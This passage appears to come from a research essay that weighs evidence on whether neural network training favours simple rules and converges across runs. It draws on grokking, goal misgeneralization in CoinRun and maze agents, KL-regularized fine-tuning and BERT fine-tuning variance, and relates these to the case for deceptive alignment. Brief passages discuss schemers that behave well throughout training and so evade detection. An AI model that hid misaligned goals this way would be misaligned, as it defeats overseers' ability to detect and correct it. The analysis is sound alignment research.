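More complicated operations tended to require a larger share of the table for networks to generalize, as a simplicity bias would predict. But for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized, even with 95% of the table. This formula is far shorter than a list of thousands of answers, but that was not enough for training to find it within 100,000 steps. The networks might have found it with more steps.

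Some runs fail even on easy operations. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on a random 40% of the table for addition modulo 53, and only 168 grokked. Some of the others might have grokked with more training, but the stopping rule is part of the training recipe. Under this recipe, some runs learned the whole table while others learned little more than the entries they had memorized.

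### Does grokking need weight decay?

In a footnote to the talk, a questioner says that grokking doesn't happen without weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. Hubinger had also understood weight decay to be the main cause, and took this as evidence for a simplicity prior built into the architecture. When the questioner pressed the point, Hubinger suggested that weight decay might be what enforces the architecture's prior or, perhaps more plausibly, that the gradient without weight decay might be too small to change anything once the network has memorized its data.

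If the first explanation is right, convergence depends on weight decay, which developers add to training and which penalizes the size of the weights, not the length of a program. If the second is right, something else causes the preference for the general rule, and weight decay only keeps the network learning.

The questioner's claim was too strong. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the division run described above, because they wanted to show how late generalization can begin. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) also reports grokking without weight decay, in a network with initial weights scaled up eightfold. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, got the same result with Nero, an optimizer that normalizes each neuron's gradient separately.

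Weight decay still makes a large difference in most experiments. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks trained on modular addition and multiplication together needed about 13,000 steps to generalize with a weight decay of 1.0, 45,000 with 0.2 and 98,000 with 0.1. With no weight decay, none generalized in the time available. Halving the decay from 0.2 to 0.1 roughly doubled the time, so networks with very little or none may simply need far longer.

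Too much weight decay prevents learning altogether. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), 20% of runs grokked addition modulo 10 without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.0. The best value also varies between training setups. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that a transformer trained with AdamW needed 5,000 times as much weight decay as a simpler network trained with SGD.

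*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) supports something close to Hubinger's second explanation. As in linear classification, the weights keep growing after a network gets every training example right, and rounding errors in computer arithmetic eventually stop it from learning. Weight decay counters both problems. The paper also cites others' observations of grokking without regularization when the loss was squared error, which does not reward ever larger outputs.

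### Circuit efficiency

Weight decay may also favour the general rule directly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of circuit, which are mechanisms inside the network that produce answers. One memorizes the training entries and the other computes the general rule. Both give each possible answer a score, called a logit, and training rewards a high logit for the right answer. Higher logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm (the Euclidean norm of its weights).

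The memorizing circuit appears first because it is faster to learn. The general circuit develops slowly but is more efficient, so gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorizing circuit. As this happens, accuracy on the rest of the table rises.

Neel Nanda and co-authors tracked the general circuit during training and found that it starts to develop before test accuracy improves. Someone who inspected a half-trained network could therefore predict the outcome, even if every run ended the same way. Hebbar and Hubinger's single scale of path dependence cannot represent this combination of early predictability and convergence across runs.

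Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. The memorizing circuit needs extra norm for each additional entry, while the general circuit does not. If the general circuit needs a squared norm of 250 and memorization needs 0.2 per entry, the two are equally efficient at 1,250 entries. Below this critical size, memorization is more efficient. Doubling the weight decay would double both penalties and leave the critical size unchanged.

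Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on addition modulo 113, whose full table has 12,769 entries. They first trained networks on the full table, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, the networks went back to memorizing and their test accuracy fell almost to zero, an effect the researchers call ungrokking. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the critical size. They also trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 entries, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of these settled at an intermediate test accuracy, possibly because both circuits contributed to their outputs.

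Ungrokking is good evidence for low path dependence, because even networks that had already learned the rule lost it when the remaining data no longer favoured it. But norm rather than code length determined the outcome. The expression (a+b)%113 has nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits per character, and each memorized answer takes about 6.8 bits. By this measure, the rule is shorter than a list of 11 or more answers, yet the networks still memorized when there were hundreds.

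A defender can reply that a network has no built-in remainder operation, so the rule takes more bits to write in weights. The rule would need to take about 9,500 bits to break even with memorizing 1,400 entries. This is possible, but then code length in an ordinary programming language would be a poor guide to what networks learn. Norm and code length also diverged in regression, where the minimum-norm fit did not have the shortest program.

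Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suspect that something else, such as the implicit bias of gradient descent, also favours the general circuit. They add that parameter norm is only one of several constraints on what a network learns.

The learning coefficient also favours the general rule. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated it for networks that had learned addition modulo various primes and for networks that had memorized tables of random answers. The estimates grew linearly with the modulus in the first group and roughly quadratically in the second. With enough data, then, the general rule has a lower norm, learning coefficient and description length than memorization, so the fact that a network learns the rule doesn't show which of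 these mattered.

### The clock and the pizza

The full modular addition table contains every possible input, so any two networks that get all of it right compute the same function. Convergence in this sense means only that all the runs reach the right answers. The networks could still use different algorithms, and comparing their outputs cannot show whether they do.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that networks use for modular addition. Both place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The clock algorithm, discovered earlier by Nanda and co-authors, adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the result. Adding the angles requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input.

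The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is on the line from the centre to 2, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 4. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. This needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU neurons. But it fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different.

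Networks compensate for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles reached 100%. Even in an intact network, the pizza algorithm gives lower logits to the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle. Two networks can therefore give the same answers with different levels of confidence.

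The architecture largely determines which algorithm appears. When Zhong and colleagues increased how much of the attention mechanism was active, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher level of attention. They also found qualitatively different solutions across random seeds. Many networks fitted neither description, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy arranged their numbers in clean circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did.

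*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of possible answers that lie close together on one of the circles. Several sets from different circles overlap most at the right answer.

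McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks, with one to four layers. They compare it to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. So runs that converge on the same algorithm at this level of description may still use different algorithms at the level Zhong and colleagues study.

The details also vary within each type. Every circle has a frequency, which determines the order of the numbers around it. Addition modulo 59 has 29 possible frequencies, so there are 118,755 ways to choose five, all of which can give the same answers.

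A network could do modular addition with just one frequency. This would be the shortest version to specify, since it needs only one circle. But McCracken and colleagues report that networks rarely learn it, because the right answer scores only slightly higher than the wrong ones. Among circuits that compute the same function, training seems to favour a clear margin between right and wrong answers over the shortest specification. If a model's simplicity means the length of its algorithm, as in Hubinger's talk, this is evidence against the claim that training always finds the simplest model.

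### One algorithm in different encodings

Networks that learn the same algorithm can still differ in ways that matter later. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that grokked addition modulo 113 with networks whose training and test accuracy improved together. The only difference in setup was the scale of the initial weights. Both kinds of network learned the same features, with each neuron mostly devoted to a single frequency.

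But some of the steadily trained networks were much easier to compress than the ones that grokked. In the most extreme case, deleting 95% of the weights lost only 5% of the accuracy, which by the researchers' measure was five times the compression possible after grokking. That network was also trained with more weight decay and was close to failing to learn. Compressibility was unrelated to test loss. It was also unrelated to the estimated learning coefficient, which is another plausible measure of simplicity.

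*Same features, different encodings*, a conference presentation of this work by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, calls the results case studies of path dependence. This report counts the scale of the initial weights as part of the recipe, so the results show that the recipe matters, but not how much chance matters once the recipe is fixed.

Sager and colleagues also found that all the training methods that grokked modular addition produced the same kind of algorithm, but the number of neurons involved depended on the method and varied little between seeds. In one comparison, networks trained with ordinary Adam reached 99.8% test accuracy, while those trained with a version that gives every neuron in a layer a gradient of equal size reached 97.6%. The parameter norms were within a few per cent of each other.

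| | Ordinary Adam | Equalized gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of neurons in use, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Share of neurons that can be removed with test accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Further training needed to learn subtraction | 640 epochs | 1,540 epochs |

A new network takes about 1,410 epochs to learn subtraction, so learning addition first helped only the networks trained with ordinary Adam. Much of their advantage came from nearly unused neurons, which they could use for the new task. Testing the networks on the addition table would not reveal this difference.

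Chance may affect the finer details. Varma and colleagues found that circuits for the same general rule varied in efficiency from seed to seed, and they suspect that the initial weights determine which circuit a network learns. The learning coefficient does not capture all of this variation. For the largest prime that Panickssery and Vaintrob studied, different runs learned between four and seven circular circuits, but their learning coefficients were within about 10% of each other.

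### Held-out entries have one right answer

These experiments support part of Hubinger's case. Networks with different seeds, architectures and optimizers repeatedly learn a general rule that the training data do not require, sometimes long after memorizing the data. This is hard to explain unless the different training setups share a strong bias.

But these results have the same limit as good generalization on test images. Every held-out entry has one right answer, so convergence shows that training can recover a true rule, but not what determines which rule it produces when two rules pass every available test. To study that, researchers would need data consistent with both rules.

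Suppose the table for addition modulo 113 contains only the 6,441 pairs whose sum is below 113, and the network can answer with any number up to 224. Researchers train it on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. Ordinary addition and addition modulo 113 give the same answer for every pair in the table, so even if the network grokked perfectly, researchers couldn't tell from the test results whether it would answer 170 or 57 to 80 + 90. By the character count used above, a+b is 48 bits shorter than (a+b)%113, so a simplicity prior would strongly favour 170. But a network that represents numbers on circles of 113 positions would answer 57.

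## Colour or shape, coin or wall: which of two fitting rules is learned

A table of sums below 113 fits both ordinary addition and addition modulo 113. Researchers have built real training sets like this, where two rules fit every example and only new data can tell them apart. Experiments with these sets are the closest laboratory counterpart to two goals that earn the same reward in training. They can show whether different runs learn the same rule and, separately, whether that rule is the simpler one.

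### Four cues that predict the same label

Hubinger says that in the colour-and-shape illustration from *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, training "always" finds the colour rule because that rule is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh et al., 2021) tested this with pictures of single objects on a black background, which differed in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In the training set these four cues always changed together, so any one of them was enough to get every label right. The test pictures mixed the cues, for instance by giving an object the colour of one class and the shape of another. With three classes, a network that relied only on colour would score 100% if the correct labels followed colour, and 33.3% if they followed any other cue.

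The researchers trained three kinds of network ten times each, with different initial weights. All three relied on colour nearly every time. Two made no use of the other cues. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the experiment, scale took its place. The results were therefore similar across runs and architectures.

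Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn to label the training pictures by that cue alone, with less than 1% error. They also measured each cue's basin of attraction by taking a network that relied on the cue, shifting its weights by a random amount and retraining it on the ambiguous pictures. The further they could shift the weights before the retrained network switched to another cue, the larger the basin.

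| Cue | Order of preference in ResNet20 | Parameters needed | Order by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

In every comparison, the networks learned the simpler cue, if simpler means needing fewer parameters. Four cues can be ranked in 24 ways, so an exact match between this ranking and the order in which the networks preferred them is unlikely to be luck, though it is only one match. Scimeca and colleagues treat the parameter count as an approximation to description length, but it is closer to the measure in Madhow and Wang's theorem, where a function is simple if a small network can compute it. A short geometric program, for example, might find an object's orientation with far fewer than 273,000 parameters.

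The basins give a slightly different ranking, with shape ahead of scale. Distance in weight space is only a rough guide to volume, so this difference doesn't refute the idea that training selects by volume. Other evidence in the paper agrees with the basins on the extreme cases. The loss was flatter around networks that relied on colour, and along a path of near-zero loss from a colour network to an orientation network, colour remained dominant until close to the orientation network.

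Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of these cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect scores on pictures like those in the training set, which suggests that the networks also used something nobody had labelled. A comparison between candidate rules can therefore miss the rule a network actually learns, and the same is true of a comparison between three kinds of goal.

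### Does cropping explain the preference?

A commenter on Hubinger's talk objected that preferences of this kind may come from the data. Image classifiers trained on photographs tend to rely more on texture, such as fur, than on the shape of the whole object. The commenter attributed this to random cropping, the common practice of training on randomly chosen parts of each picture. A small crop often cuts off an object's outline but keeps its texture. The commenter said that networks reliably learn shape with larger crops.

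*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) supports the main point with a comparison across four architectures, in which networks trained on centre crops relied less on texture than networks trained on random crops. The standard random crop can keep as little as 8% of a picture, and raising that minimum also reduced the texture bias.

Hubinger replied that it makes little sense to ask whether data or inductive bias matters more, because both are essential and varying either one while fixing the other can produce almost any algorithm. This seems right, but it makes the observed preferences harder to use as evidence for a simplicity bias. If cropping makes shape less predictive of the label, the two rules no longer fit the training data equally well, and a network may learn texture simply because it fits better. Scimeca and colleagues avoid most of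 this problem by making every cue equally predictive.

### A yellow line in a maze

An agent also seemed to learn colour rather than shape in an experiment with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out trials in which the red line blocked the way.

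In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to look for the cause. They changed only the random seed between runs, which affected both the initial weights and the training mazes. In the original test, most agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the line was green instead, many agents chose it and others still chose the gem.

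The explanation lies in how computers encode colour. An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. On a black background, a green line is invisible in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid can see only the gem. If it relies on the green grid instead, it can see both objects, and only the line has the familiar shape.

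To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and let 100 agents choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Their choices in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. This supports the explanation, but much of the variation remains unaccounted for.

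The runs differed in which grid the agents used. The rules "look in the red grid" and "look in the green grid" are about equally long, so a simplicity prior would assign them similar probabilities and predict a roughly even split. The experiment is evidence against the claim that every run ends in the same model, but not against a preference for short descriptions. It also shows that "colour or shape" misdescribes the choice these agents faced.

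Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who repeated the run a dozen times would probably never see such an agent.

### Two operations that share half a table

Modular addition can be made ambiguous by training on entries where two operations agree. Researchers did this with two ways of combining rearrangements of a set of objects. Each element pairs an even rearrangement (one that takes an even number of swaps) with a switch that is on or off. In one operation, the switch changes how the rearrangements combine, which gives the ordinary rule for carrying out one rearrangement after another. In the other, the rearrangements and switches combine separately.

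For five objects, the two operations agree on 55% of the table's entries. The researchers trained networks on all of these entries, then checked the rest to see which operation each network had learned. They also ran a larger experiment with four objects.

| Objects | Networks | Ordinary rearrangements | Separate switch | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 100 | about 4% | about 6% | about 90% |
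| Four | 10,000 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 93% |

Runs with identical settings but different initial weights agreed on the part of the table that the data covered, but clearly disagreed elsewhere. When the researchers trained on only 60% of the shared entries, every network predicted the other shared entries correctly. A developer who tested these networks only on shared entries would have seen perfect convergence.

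What the networks learned also depended on which operations were paired. In one pair, they learned only the operation in which the order of the two elements doesn't matter, which looks like the simpler rule. In another pair, they learned neither. The researchers could not find any measure of an operation's own complexity by which networks always preferred the simpler operation.

Measurements of the trained networks were more informative. In the four-object experiment, networks that learned the ordinary operation tended to have a lower learning coefficient, a smaller weight norm and a lower training loss. The ordinary operation was therefore simpler by two of the usual measures, and networks learned it 13 times as often as the alternative, a preference of about 3.7 bits. But the learning coefficient and the training loss were so closely correlated that the researchers could not tell which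 measure, if any, explained the preference. Many networks that learned neither operation also had low values.

The initial weights determined each result, because training used all the data at every step and had no other source of randomness. To find out when a result became hard to change, the researchers slightly changed the weights at different points and continued training. They found that this happened some time after the start, but well before anyone could tell which rule the network was learning from its answers on the rest of the table.

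Networks sometimes partly lost a rule they had already learned. The researchers also took networks that had learned one operation from a sample of its full table and trained them further on only the entries the two operations share. About 7% of the networks that had learned the ordinary operation partly lost it, and 8% of those that had learned the other operation partly lost that one. These networks still got every shared entry right.

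### Brackets and questions

In another task, networks sort strings of brackets into two classes. They can do this by checking either that a string contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets are properly nested. The string ")(" passes only the first check. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* reports that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, consistently learned the nesting rule, while transformers learned different rules depending on the seed and the training settings. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes the same choice in a large set of models with perfect validation accuracy and finds that independently trained models cluster around systematic rules.

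For a single type of bracket, counting has the shorter program, which adds one for each opening bracket, subtracts one for each closing bracket and checks that the total ends at zero. A program for nesting must also check that the total never falls below zero. The LSTMs agreed closely between runs, but they favoured nesting, the rule with the slightly longer program. The difference in length is small enough that another programming language could remove it, so this is weak evidence against a simplicity prior.

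Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For a statement such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network can move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or the main verb's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule), and both rules give the same question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule correctly gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

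Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged. Qin and colleagues varied which ones, and trained 50 networks with different seeds on each version of the data. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle (as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), all 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all of them had such a clause, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Every network scored 100% on test questions that fitted both rules.

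When the two kinds of statement were mixed, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs settled on one rule and applied it everywhere, so their accuracy on the revealing questions was close to either 100% or 0%. Others kept switching between the rules during training, while their accuracy on ordinary test questions stayed constant. In those runs, the final rule depends partly on when training stops.

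The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than about five structures among the copied statements, networks memorized them and applied neither rule generally. With five to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues found the same three stages in data that favoured the linear rule. Path dependence can therefore be high or low for the same architecture and optimizer, depending on the data.

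A defender of the simplicity prior can point out that the whole network has to be simple, even though the linear rule looks simpler if we consider only the questions. To copy statements with a clause in the middle, a network must track which verb belongs to which subject, and Qin and colleagues argue that a tree structure does this more efficiently. Once the network has that structure, applying it to questions may add very little complexity. Hubinger similarly compares the length of goals given a world model that every candidate already has. This explanation fits the results well, but Qin and colleagues did not measure the complexity of either rule in the trained networks.

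### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, and this result was consistent across random seeds.

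The coin had some effect on the agent's behaviour. An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent would run into an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing it in new levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

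A defender of the simplicity bias can cite this result, because training produced a more general tendency to seek the coin even though an agent could have done well on the mixed levels by memorizing the unusual ones and going right in the rest. The result also fits Hubinger's premise, which the talk illustrates with CoinRun, that varied training removes crude substitutes.

Other tasks needed more variation in the training data. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they spread the cheese over a larger region, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though this rule no longer fitted the training data perfectly.

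"Go right" is shorter than "find the coin and go to it" by almost any measure, so agents in CoinRun seem to have learned the simpler rule. However, Langosco and colleagues did not measure complexity, and they suggest that agents might also learn substitute goals because these can give more frequent feedback. In one of their games, agents collected keys and earned a reward for each chest they opened. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

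CoinRun also provides some evidence about whether one bias operates the same way throughout a model, as the argument about goals requires. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then replaced the wall with one that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, even though the critic's estimates fell. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels, and Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases.

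Developers can also change how training weights the levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training that minimizes the largest regret. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always goes right can earn 99.9% of the possible reward on average, but in the unusual level its regret is the full reward. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive approximate training for average reward, but not training that achieves the minimax objective. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random sampling of levels, although they did not always achieve that objective.

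This method relies on levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour, so it would not help against a schemer that behaved well throughout training.

### Goals learned one after another

Most of these experiments train a model on a single task from start to finish. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen in training. They fitted a single score to each object, and for about 90% of the pairs held back from the fit, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never had to choose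 between two rewarded objects in training.

In these agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of Hubinger's illustration. The agents were still drawn to features of the first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger and they learned less about the second goal's new features.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1, every feature starts at 0, and colour and shape share each increase equally.

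| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

After the agent has learned to value the red cross, a black cross already has a value of 0.5 because of its shape. The remaining 0.5 is split between "black" and "cross", so black gets only 0.25. In both sequences the agent ends up valuing both crosses at 1 or more, but the first agent would choose a red ring over a black one, and the second would do the opposite.

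Each stage moves the values to the nearest point where the new goal reaches its target, much as gradient descent did in the regression with two weights. An early influence can therefore last here too.

This effect of training order is a form of path dependence, though developers can control it by choosing the order of the stages. The effect was fairly small overall, since a version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' preferences almost as well. Brown and Young trained each sequence with one random seed, so their results don't show how much repeated runs of the same sequence would differ.

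The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others. If shape counts twice as strongly as colour, training on a red cross gives four-fifths of the value to the shape and one-fifth to the colour. Brown and Young call this strength salience and estimate it from the agents' choices, so it cannot independently test whether agents favour the simpler feature. Colour is much simpler than shape by the parameter counts of Scimeca and colleagues, but shape had the stronger influence here. Their networks and pictures were different, and shape might be easier to learn in these mazes. Testing whether description length has its own effect would require varying the description lengths of two competing goals while keeping their salience equal.

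## Fine-tuned language models: selection that starts from a pretrained network

Brown and Young's maze agents were still drawn to features of their first goal after learning a second. Language models also learn in stages. They are pretrained on text, then fine-tuned for a job such as answering questions. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones, so when the fine-tuning data fit more than one behaviour, the pretrained network can determine which one the model learns. A short derivation shows how this happens for one common fine-tuning method.

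### One optimum, whatever the route

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response y to a prompt and receives a reward r(y). Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Write π0(y) for the probability that the pretrained model gives a response and π(y) for the probability after fine-tuning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over the fine-tuned model's responses. Training then tries to maximize

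J(π) = (average reward under π) − β·KL(π‖π0),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the optimum is

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z. Putting this into J gives

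J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term is a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the only optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayes's rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula covers rewards based on human preferences and on automatic checks of correctness.

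Nothing in J depends on how the model got where it is. Any training run that reaches the optimum ends with the same probabilities, so path dependence is zero. Description length doesn't appear either. For two responses a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = π0(a)/π0(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the pretrained odds survive unchanged.

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B | Anything else |
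|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained probability | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability at the optimum (β = 0.2) | 89.4% | 9.9% | 0.7% |

The ratio of A to B starts at 9 to 1 and stays there. If B's description were ten bits shorter than A's, a simplicity prior would favour B by 1,024 to 1, but the optimum would still favour A.

The pretrained model's probabilities may already contain a simplicity bias, since it too began with random weights. GPT-3's preference for sequences generated by short formulas is some evidence for this. But pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. If people in the text do A nine times as often as B, a good predictor will learn odds of 9 to 1, even if B is much easier to describe.

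The rewards also have to be almost exactly equal. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that the balance between rewards and pretrained probabilities depends on β. With β = 0.001, which they give as an example of a weak penalty, a reward just 0.01 lower for A would turn odds of 9 to 1 in its favour into about 2,400 to 1 against it. A weak penalty therefore makes the pretrained model almost irrelevant when rewards differ, but it doesn't make a rare behaviour more likely when its reward only equals that of a common one.

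The formula describes responses to the prompts used in training. An aligned model and a schemer that respond identically to those prompts are both at the optimum. The formula doesn't determine what either does on other prompts. To apply the 9-to-1 result to goals, we would have to assume that the pretrained model contains something like a probability for each goal and that fine-tuning updates those probabilities in the same way.

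### When training stops short of the optimum

Real training runs stop before reaching π*, and some have no KL penalty. Without one, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. If A and B tie for the highest reward, the objective no longer determines how probability is split between them.

The training method then determines which behaviour is favoured. Suppose the example in the table has no penalty and the model has one adjustable score for each behaviour. The basic reinforcement learning method raises a behaviour's score in proportion to how often the model tries it and how far its reward exceeds the average. The model initially tries A nine times as often as B, so A's score rises nine times as fast. By the time the model earns the reward on 90% of attempts, the odds of A over B have grown from 9 to 1 to about 25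 to 1, and at 99% they are about 80 to 1. With enough samples to average out chance, this happens on every run, so it is a bias of the training method rather than an effect of history, and it favours whatever was common at the start.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse onto a few outcomes comes from maximizing average reward itself. A KL penalty only opposes this pressure, so developers must tune it carefully. A network may also be unable to represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes very simple language models, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, trained with rewards of zero or one. In runs from eight random base models, the share of valid outputs approached 100% while their variety collapsed, and the trained models ended up further from the target distribution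 than other models of the same kind. All eight runs collapsed in the same way, but they did not converge on the distribution expected from the derivation.

In practice, an explicit KL penalty may matter less than when training stops. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that such penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from the pretrained one. Both methods keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one.

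### A hundred versions of BERT

The 9-to-1 result concerns the odds within one fine-tuned model. Hubinger's main example of high path dependence comes from an experiment on a separate question, whether two fine-tunings of the same pretrained model generalize alike.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to classify whether the first of two sentences implies the second. All runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

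On new examples of the usual kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two models chosen at random gave the same label 93.1% of the time, and all 100 models labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to expose crude rules. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words of the second sentence appear in the first will answer that it does. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

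This is strong evidence of path dependence, since the data and recipe were fixed and the differences between runs were small. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and co-authors later found that the models that used syntax lie in a separate basin of the loss from those that relied on word overlap. That suggests two distinct types of model, with a barrier between them that further training might not cross.

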